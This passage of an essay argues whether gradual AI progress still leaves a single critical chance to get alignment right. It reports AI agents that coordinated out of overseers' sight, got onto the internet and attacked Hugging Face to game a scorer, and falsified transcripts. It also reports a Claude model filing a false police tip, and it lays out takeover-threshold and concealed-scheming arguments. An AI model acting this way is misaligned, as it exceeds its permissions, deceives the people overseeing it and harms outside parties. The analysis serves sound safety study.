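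Developers can also ask outsiders to check their conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently. Anthropic's models caused several incidents in 2026. None came near a catastrophe, so they do not refute this estimate, but they give a better idea of how long misbehaviour can continue before a developer finds it.

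### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had told the agents to hack the practice targets in ExploitGym and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

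Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers.

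The attack came two months after agents first began leaving one another messages. OpenAI's account and its technical report give the order of events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another during training | No recorded response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this, and some use of the message board |
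| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared software service | An alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion and shut the service down |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
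| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert, traced the break-in to its agents and said so publicly |

The break-in did not require a sudden gain in capability. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and complicated forms of cheating had both become more common over the course of a training run. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after learning what had happened.

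People also saw important signs and carried on. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI responded on 5 July, but to a security problem. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests.

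The incident also involved cooperation between agents, which ExploitGym was not designed to measure because it scores each agent on its own task. By working together, the agents reached milestones that METR thought none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This cooperation among hundreds of agents is the nearest thing in the 2026 record to an unnoticed gain in capability. But the agents had been communicating for two months, and part of the gain came from pooling the work of many runs, without any single model becoming much more capable.

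### How much the investigators could see

METR's report is the best outside account of the agents' behaviour, but it covers only part of the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the period from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier messages or most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not question the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

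Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised these limits. One objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI but had accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

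The investigators needed those models because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The commenters worried that this kind of oversight would get harder. One pointed out that agents might cooperate without any single transcript showing it, and that an employee might have to oversee hundreds or thousands of agents by reading summaries written by other AIs.

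The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those METR examined, although the cases it saw were all small experiments. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood, wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. The incident is therefore weak evidence of a plot against OpenAI, but a system that did want to deceive people could falsify its records to do so.

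### A false tip and a seven-month delay

Some of Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. A model that can recognise tests might behave better in them, but it might also do real damage if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

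Anthropic found those three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests with internet access, as the company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, among the missed tests. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as severe. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have missed another serious break-in, though it relied on Claude to recognise one.

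On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

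Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

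Anthropic failed to notice one action in a huge number of records, and that action, filling in a web form, required no new or dangerous ability. This doesn't show that Anthropic would miss a large jump in ability. A model that suddenly became much more capable would probably do better on many tasks at once, which would be far easier to see unless the model hid it. The false tip is more relevant to what might happen after a dangerous system existed. If a company takes more than two months to find a clumsy lie, a system trying to avoid attention might have at least that long to act.

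Anthropic did find the tip, though, and published an account of it and other unintended actions on real websites, all of which it considered minimal in impact. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already described a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. These responses are evidence that developers notice some of what their models do, but they came after the incidents and don't show how many other cases remain undiscovered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

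### Whether people act on warnings

Collier expects gradual progress to produce many warnings. She pointed out that even *AI 2027* depicts AIs becoming more capable and more power-seeking over years, giving people "plenty of chances to catch them in the act". Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that nobody denies there will be warning signs. He thought developers were already seeing a "steady trickle of red flags", but that these were not blatant enough to make most developers change course. In *AI 2027*, people can still fail to use their many chances to notice the danger before they lose control.

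Collier's argument is strong if people miss warnings by accident, but much weaker if they keep missing them for the same reason. Suppose a company gets five warnings, each a chance to stop a dangerous system, and has a 50% probability of acting on each one. If these probabilities are independent, the company will act at least once about 97% of the time. But if half of all companies would act on any clear warning, and the other half would ignore every warning for fear of falling behind, the probability that a given company acts is 50%, whether it gets one warning or five.

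The events at OpenAI give each side some support. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and the tests continued. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. This response was much larger than the one Harms had described in 2025, but it came only after the agents had attacked another company. By late August, OpenAI was gradually restarting some of the work.

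OpenAI has since tried to make the response to a warning depend less on the judgement of whoever is on call. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would have helped on 27 June if that alert had been rated severe enough. It would help less against an AI that could do irreversible damage in under 30 minutes or that never triggered an alert.

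In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents left tens of thousands of messages for people to find and seldom tried to hide. Collier's argument depends on later systems continuing to make visible mistakes, even as they get better at avoiding mistakes.

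## Why danger can arrive suddenly when progress is gradual

After the attack on Hugging Face, people could still shut the agents down, read their messages and change how they ran tests. The agents could do real damage, but they were far from able to take over the world. If a later system can take over and tries to, people may not get the chance to study what went wrong. AI could reach that level through the same modest improvements developers already make every few months.

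The main reason to think the danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump is that an AI's abilities can rise smoothly, but an attempted takeover either succeeds or fails. People can learn only from attempts that fail. If alignment fails on the *first critical try*, the first run of a system able to take over, people can't correct it, however many years the system's abilities took to develop.

### Before and after

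*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, AI can't kill everyone or resist people's attempts to align it. In the second, a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI during the first period, while they can still survive their mistakes, and the alignment has to hold in the second. They can run as many experiments as they like on weaker systems, but none of those systems really has the option of taking over.

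Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can take over to testing how a co-worker, Bob, would behave as dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town because the people there are watching and can throw him out, so his good behavior is weak evidence of how he would behave with an army.

Developers could test an AI by tricking it into thinking it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is different from one that can build a real weapon or escape route and understand it in detail. Most engineers don't have this problem. A car company can learn a lot from crash tests because the cars it sells are almost exact copies of the ones it crashes, and a car doesn't handle differently when it is being watched. One commenter compared a superintelligence to a satellite with a "test mode"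 and a "launch mode" that run different code. Its engineers could run it in test mode for years and still not know what it would do in launch mode.

Gradual progress doesn't remove this difference. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected that AI capabilities were growing continuously, with no sharp line between before and after. Yudkowsky replied that year that people can observe and learn from some failures, but other failures kill the observer. Continuous movement from the first kind to the second, he wrote, "does not change the need to generalize across them".

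### The dragon story

Yudkowsky had made the same point to Shlegeris earlier that year with a story about somebody raising a dragon in a city. While the dragon is small, its owner can make mistakes and learn from them. One day it will be strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down, and whatever the owner learned from the young dragon must then work on the adult the first time.

Yudkowsky then varies the story. The dragon might take ten years to mature instead of a day. There might be a hundred dragons that mature at slightly different times, whose owners each believe their own dragon will serve them. The city still faces a day when the dragons are strong enough to destroy it and nobody has tested the plan for controlling dragons that strong.

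The dragons in the second version don't grow fast, their growth doesn't break with any trend, everyone in the city can see it, and no dragon is far ahead of the rest. The city is still in danger, even though the story has none of the four properties that make critics doubt the first night in the Sable story. But the story assumes that the dragons will eventually be strong enough to burn the city and that people will keep raising them until then. Someone who doubts that AI could ever overpower humanity has no reason to be persuaded by it.

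### How small gains become a large change

Small gains on each part of a task can greatly improve performance on the whole task, as with the five-digit sums in the dispute over emergent abilities. The effect is stronger when the task has more parts. If a takeover takes 1,000 steps that all have to work, and each step succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^1000.

| Chance that a step works | Average errors in 1,000 steps | Chance that the plan works |
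|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom row, each step becomes about one percentage point more reliable, while the plan's chance of success rises from one in 23,000 to nine in ten. Someone who measured only single steps would see a slight improvement in an AI that was already very good.

The change is steep but takes time. If the error rate halved every six months, the plan's chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 8%, then 29%, then 54%, over a year and a half. A rise that large would happen overnight only if the error rate fell just as suddenly.

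The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that failure at one doesn't change the odds of failure at the others. Real steps often fail for the same reason. Suppose the defenders are equally likely to be alert or careless, and each step works 99% of the time if they are alert and 99.99% of the time if they are careless. The average step works about 99.5% of the time. If the steps were independent, the plan would succeed in fewer than 1% of cases, but here it succeeds in 45%. When failures share a cause, the plan has a real chance of success much earlier, and that chance then rises more gradually as the AI improves.

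It also assumes that the AI can't recover from an error. If the AI repairs nine errors out of ten, a plan whose steps work 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time. An AI that gets better at repairing errors while making fewer of them would cross the threshold faster. Suppose it starts with a 1% error rate and fails to repair half of its errors, and both figures halve every six months. The plan's chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 29% after six months and 73% after a year. But an error might alert the defenders and make every later step harder, so the AI would cross the threshold later.

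Competition between people and machines has produced similar changes. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, notes that chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for forty years, yet grandmasters went from expecting to win 90% of their games against computers to losing 90% within ten years. A change that large requires a gain of about 760 points, which would take fifteen years at that pace, so Jones's dates don't quite fit his trend. Fifteen years is still much less than forty, though it gave chess players plenty of time to see the change coming.

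An AI's own choices could make the change more abrupt. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only once the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and then makes its attempt. Its chances improve gradually, but people who watch only its behaviour see no change until the last day. This requires an AI that is patient and good at hiding what it wants, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were neither.

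A takeover would probably require several abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research. If one lags behind, people have more time to study the others. But the others keep improving in the meantime and could become very strong, so a modest gain in the lagging ability could then make a takeover possible.

In an online conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason not to expect many such thresholds. At any point, people will do whatever AI can't, so each new ability makes less difference. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for our ancestors only because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky said that something like this was part of his own model, and was why he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it could bypass the human economy altogether. Ngo's point is a good reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow smoothly,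 but it applies less well to takeover, because people wouldn't knowingly fill the gaps in an AI's plan to overthrow them.

### A network that went from unbeaten to always beaten

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured some small thresholds of this kind. It tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, only six more, but finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

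The change was much starker on a harder range called Zero Energy, which the institute spent five months building. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The head of the institute, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

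Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a smaller but still large difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On another set, it rose from 17% to 39% for the hard challenges, and neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" ones. Zero Energy seems to have been at a level of difficulty where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. A much easier or harder test would not have shown the change.

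It's less clear how smooth the underlying progress was. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the task length would have grown by about 80% between July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and November, when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. But some models had already beaten the projection, so the real gain may have been larger. The result is consistent with steady progress past a threshold, but an unusually large improvement from one model to the next may also have contributed.

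The test conditions helped the models in several ways. The institute says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect how the models would behave in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, but didn't give them login details. The network had automatic defences, but no security team was watching it or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. However, the models had no internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

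The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". A model can meet OpenAI's definition by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. That is a serious ability, but taking over the world would require far more than breaking into one network that nobody is guarding. The models were also doing what the testers had asked, and the test didn't measure whether they would attack anyone for reasons of their own, escape detection or keep control of what they had captured. Because the network was a simulation, the institute could observe the models crossing the threshold, then publish the results and start planning a better test.

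### Whether any one system is critical

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, rejected the idea of a critical try in a 2025 reply to Harms. He agreed that a very fast takeoff would give people only one chance, because a company's experiment could become able to take over the world before anyone fixed its faults. Without such a fast takeoff, he expected many AI systems to gradually take on more control over a long period, with no single release that had to be perfectly aligned. Developers could release imperfect systems, see how they failed and fix the problems in later versions, as they had done with Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved badly in public.

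Barnett compared gradual AI progress to genetic engineering. If people kept improving the technology, engineered humans would eventually be smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else. But nobody would ever build "the superhuman", because each generation would be only a little more capable than the last. Each would also hold more of the wealth and important jobs. At some point engineered humans could seize power by force if they all worked together, but Barnett thought they would more likely gain it through ordinary politics and business.

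One commenter replied that a try is critical if people couldn't regain control after it went wrong, whatever the machine or its level of intelligence. To deny that such a try will ever happen, Barnett has to hold that people will be able to contain every failure, however capable AI becomes. If people hand over control gradually, they may not notice when they can no longer take it back. Similarly, a family that owns a whole company and sells 5% of it every year can no longer outvote the other shareholders after the tenth sale, even though that sale is no larger than the first.

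The family may be happy with how the other shareholders vote, and those shareholders may never all vote the same way. Barnett's objection is strongest when control passes to many systems over decades and people correct the worst faults along the way. People could then lose the power to reverse the change and still not suffer a catastrophe. But another commenter doubted that people would stop in time if things were going badly. The commenter said people were already arguing against a ban because so much of the stock market depended on AI investment, and expected such pressures to grow.

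### Takeover as a contest

Collier objected that the ability to take over is a "two-place function" that depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, so no particular IQ makes a system capable of world domination. She expects a huge range of abilities at which AI exceeds human experts but still can't overthrow humanity by itself, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond, with or without the help of other AIs.

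A good objection to any argument that goes straight from "superintelligent" to "able to take over" is that defences can improve too. In the 1,000-step model, p, the AI's reliability at each step, depends on the defences it faces. Better defences that cut p from 99.99% to 99.9% would lower the plan's chance of success from 90% to 37%, even if the AI didn't change. If defences kept improving as fast as the AI, it might never reach the threshold.

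The level of capability an AI needs to take over can also fall. Defenders can lower it by accident when they give a system more access or switch off a safeguard. The set-up mistake in the Zero Energy test gave the models a better starting position without making them more capable. A critical try could happen in the same way, with an AI that people had been running safely for months.

One of Collier's critics also doubted that defenders could keep up forever. For some years, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the person mostly adds mistakes. The critic expected something similar to happen to human control of AI. People might still be able to rely on other AIs for their defence, as Collier suggested, but then it would matter a great deal whether those AIs were on their side.

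### Many chances or one

Barak objects more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares have a "binary" view of AI, with sharp lines where he sees a continuum. For instance, they contrast machines that people craft with AI systems that people grow and don't understand. Barak points out that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, since it has tens of millions of lines of code developed over decades. People still find new security holes in it, but they can use and change it. He thinks the line between today's AI and superintelligence is just as blurred, because different skills will pass the human level at different times and there will be no single moment when AI becomes superhuman.

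Barak concludes that society will become more powerful as the danger grows, because people will have better AI to help them. He also concludes that people will see many accidents, of increasing severity, long before an AI can give the whole world twelve kinds of cancer. He accepts that they might explain these accidents away and still end up in a very bad place, but in that case, he wrote, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

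One commenter asked Barak whether AI would ever be able to take over if it tried, comparing that moment to a football team's first real match after months of training. Barak answered that there is no single match day, because AI systems are already at work in the world and do a little more each year. But he agreed that once they are deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could cause damage up to the level of extinction if they all suddenly turned malicious. He disagrees mainly about how much people will have seen of AI systems at work by then.

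He thinks it very unlikely that a whole series of models would hide their goals perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Having many systems should make hiding harder. If twenty misaligned systems each had an independent 5% chance of revealing their goals, at least one would do so about 64% of the time. Copies of the same model would probably make similar decisions, though, so the chance could be much closer to 5%.

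Greenblatt described a case in which the warnings Barak expects would stop too soon. Suppose AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions and are willing to wait for one another, but would need to be far more capable to take over. People could then study only the weaker AIs that get caught, which might differ in important ways from the ones that don't. Progress could be as gradual as Barak expects, and people would see fewer failures as the danger grew. Greenblatt called the example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and he broadly agreed with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance.

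Barak and Yudkowsky could both be right. People could have many chances to notice that their methods aren't working and still be unable to recover if the methods fail in a system that can take over.

### Why a critical try need not fail

The argument from thresholds shows that a first critical try can happen under gradual progress, as long as AI at some point becomes able to take over and people can't undo a successful takeover. A slow takeoff would leave more time to prepare for that try than a fast one, but wouldn't eliminate it.

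We can't infer from this how the first critical try will turn out. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on that try, but he denies that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as the same. Shlegeris made a similar reply to the dragon story. He agreed that no plan can remove all risk when conditions change, but noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that an alignment method will probably fail, Yudkowsky needs to identify what will change and explain why the method won't work after that change.

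In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong discussion, a sceptic argued that alignment only needs to be good enough, like car safety, which engineers improve step by step without ever "solving" it. Another commenter offered the space shuttle *Challenger* as a counterexample. It broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its boosters, and a small change in temperature determined whether those seals held in the hot gas. The sceptic replied that AI *might* be like this, but that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires it to be almost certain.

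Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers sometimes get something right the first time when they have reliable tools and a theory that predicts well, but they think AI developers have neither. Whether that is true depends on the state of alignment research, not on the speed of takeoff.

One success would not end the danger, because each more capable generation of AI could bring another critical try. If developers had a 95% chance of succeeding at each try, independently of the others, they would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten. With a 99.5% chance at each try, they would have about a 95% chance. We can't infer from the existence of a threshold whether either per-try figure is realistic.

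## What gradual progress gives people time to do

Developers' chance of passing a critical try depends partly on what people have learned by then. If AI progresses slowly, people have longer to study weaker systems and build safeguards. The extra time helps only if people use it to learn from weaker systems, and only if those lessons still apply to a system that can take over.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he expects people to learn a lot from failures before then. He agrees that a scientific problem would be incredibly hard without such feedback, but points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures. They can also measure their progress in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, against standards they can't yet meet.

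Christiano thinks the bigger difficulty is that nothing forces anyone to do this work. A company can sell a useful AI without having solved alignment, whereas an airline can't keep selling tickets if its planes keep crashing. He therefore expects that having to get the critical try right makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

Yudkowsky has argued that many alignment problems won't be visible in advance, because an AI may learn to look aligned. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in weaker systems. Solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them, and if they fail, the other problems hardly matter because people will die anyway. If he is right, deception is the most important thing to study while AI is still weak, and it would be especially dangerous for researchers to believe wrongly that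 they had solved it.

### From today's techniques to a different world

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes say that if anyone builds superintelligence *with techniques like today's*, everyone dies. The title of their book leaves out the condition about techniques. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris is sympathetic to the narrower claim, but he thinks they need a "tricky hypothesis" to get from it to the title. He considers two candidates.

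One argument is that the world will still look much like today's when somebody builds superintelligence. This could be true if superintelligence arrives very soon, or if weaker AI has little effect before then. Shlegeris used to argue this himself, until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. The other argument is that the world will look very different, but the differences won't change the outcome. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this one, since they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or that weaker AI will be unimportant. He complains that they barely defend it in their book.

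A sudden jump would make the similar-world hypothesis much more plausible. Without one, people might work alongside powerful AI for years, and researchers would have far more experience of AIs taking unintended actions with bad consequences. By late 2026, developers had already seen their own agents attack another company, which nobody had seen when Shlegeris wrote his review. An argument about what would happen to the developers of 2025 therefore no longer describes the situation of developers now, though they could still fail to avoid a catastrophe.

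Shlegeris doesn't think people are safe. He would support a book that called human survival "pretty unclear" and demanded that AI companies keep the risk of extinction extremely low. When a commenter said that people might end up okay by accident, he answered that this is a valid objection to the claim that AI is almost guaranteed to cause an existential catastrophe, but not to the claim that it *might* cause one.

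In his exchange with Yudkowsky about the dragons, Shlegeris also said that AIs might begin to plot against people at one level of ability and become able to overpower them at another. He sees no strong reason why these levels should be close together. If AIs start plotting long before they can overpower people, people can catch weak plotters and find out which remedies work. If they start long after, people will have AIs that are more capable than humans and still willing to help.

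The pace of progress determines how long either period lasts. Suppose AIs start plotting when their capability is four doublings short of what a takeover requires. If capability doubles every four months, researchers have sixteen months to study the plotters, but if it doubles every week, they have four weeks. One participant in the exchange objected that if the gap in ability is wide, researchers may learn little about very strong plotters by studying very weak ones. Slow progress partly avoids this problem because it gives researchers more time with AIs that are only slightly too weak to be dangerous.

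### AI that helps to align its successors

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, the takeoff itself. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he says people should first ask whether humans can align or control an AI slightly weaker than AGI, rather than whether they can align a strong superintelligence. They should then ask whether humans and that AI can align AGI, then whether all of them together can align something a little stronger, and so on. Progressing in these steps would give people a huge amount of AI labour for alignment research, and a much better idea of what the first superintelligence will be like.

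Christiano also expects AI to be useful before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can probably greatly speed up alignment research too. He adds that developers using current training methods can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, and don't have to leap from low to high intelligence.

Such a chain depends on the help improving faster than the problem gets harder. The invented numbers below are for five generations of AI, starting with a 10% chance that people fail to align the first.

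| Chance of failure in each later generation | The five chances | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% | 82% |
| Unchanged | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 59% |
| One and a half times the previous one | 10%, 15%, 23%, 34%, 51% | 19% |

The calculation assumes that people notice a failure only when it is too late. If they can spot a misaligned generation and return to the previous one, they do better than the table suggests. They do worse if a misaligned AI hides its goals and then helps to train its successors, as Sable does, because every later check depends on an AI that has a reason to undermine it.

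Christiano grants that AI help doesn't guarantee a solution to alignment, since it isn't obvious why AIs would solve it if people can't. But he thinks people can check research far more easily than they can produce it, so they needn't trust every idea an AI suggests. This is certainly true of mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but less clearly true of a method for aligning an AI stronger than any on which people can safely test the method.

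A commenter on Shlegeris's review was more doubtful. The book compares alignment research to alchemy, and the commenter said that Shlegeris in effect hoped to get from alchemy to the first moon landing in about three years, which they decided after some thought was "only moderately crazy". If AI does most of the research, three calendar years could contain far more than three years' worth of it. But AI would also speed up work on capabilities. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of work at today's pace and superintelligence needs ten. If both go ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in one year and alignment takes three. To gain from AI labour, people would have to use more of it on alignment than on capabilities, or slow down capabilities work.

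### Work that may be insufficient

Collier thought Yudkowsky and Soares believed present research was irrelevant to superintelligence. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms answers that they consider the research *insufficient*. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but everyone dies if the attempt fails.

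Harms agrees that a long, slow period with weaker AIs would help. He compares it to practising on easy enemies in a video game before facing the final boss, but says the practice doesn't give the player a second attempt at the boss. He also thinks weaker AIs might not scheme, because they would gain nothing by it. The first AI to put a lot of effort into scheming might therefore be the first one that could succeed. Harms has heard arguments for and against this and finds it hard to judge.

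MacAskill responded to the same point when another defender of the book made it. He asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient, even with help from nearly human-level AI and the extra time gained by keeping such AI under control. A commenter asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be *sufficient*. Both questions are fair, but MacAskill's challenges the view that catastrophe is nearly certain, while the commenter's challenges the view that it is safe to go ahead. MacAskill has put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, so he doesn't claim that it is safe.

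Yudkowsky illustrated for Shlegeris why partial success might not be enough. In his example, two dozen things change between AIs that can't kill everyone and AIs that can. People see early signs of twelve and deliberately produce six more in the laboratory, but the last six surprise them. Everyone dies because the surprises break a third of their solutions, even though the other two-thirds still work.

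A commenter objected that two-thirds ought to be plenty. Whether it is depends on how many of the solutions have to work. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. People have about a 9% chance of surviving if they need all six, and a 99.9% chance if any one is enough. One might be enough when several monitors watch for the same bad behaviour, since a single alarm could lead to the system being shut down. But solutions to six separate problems can't substitute for one another, and six similar monitors might all miss the same thing.

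Shlegeris also doubted that so many things would change at once, because machine learning doesn't normally have many massive discontinuities. If progress is gradual, many of the surprises should come one at a time, while people can still survive them. Yudkowsky's illustration is most persuasive if the six surprises come together, which is much more likely after a sudden jump.

### The sharp left turn

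In 2022 Soares gave a reason to expect many alignment methods to fail together. He predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point start to generalise much more widely than its alignment, and called this a *sharp left turn*. An AI that reasons well in one area can often do so in others, because false beliefs and bad plans cause failures it can learn from in any area. Wrong goals don't get corrected in the same way, since an AI can pursue them very successfully. Training that kept it well behaved on familiar tasks might therefore stop working as its abilities spread to new ones.

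Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end fairly well. Then people became able to do things far beyond anything in their ancestors' lives, and they invented contraception.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to this kind of comparison because natural selection can only change genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. People brought up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, for example, usually come to condemn it too. Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and easy to correct, humans would quite likely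 be so across the present range of human ability, though the breeding might stop working far beyond that range.

A sharp left turn need not happen overnight. Byrnes uses the term for the change from AIs that depend on developers for new training to AIs that can keep learning on their own without limit. People kept learning on their own in this way as they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. Byrnes would bet that the change in AI will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to squander that time.

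One of Soares's readers thought slower change would help a great deal. If each model is only 10% more capable than the one before, an alignment method that works on one model will probably work on the next. But 25 such steps make a model almost eleven times as capable, so developers would have to check and repair the method many times along the way. Soares's argument counts against this approach if the method fails in ways that developers can't see, or only once an AI can resist repairs.

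### What has carried over so far

Barnett and colleagues cite OpenAI's models as evidence that repair works. They write that repeated fixes from GPT-1 to GPT-5 made language models much easier to control, although the company had no general solution to alignment.

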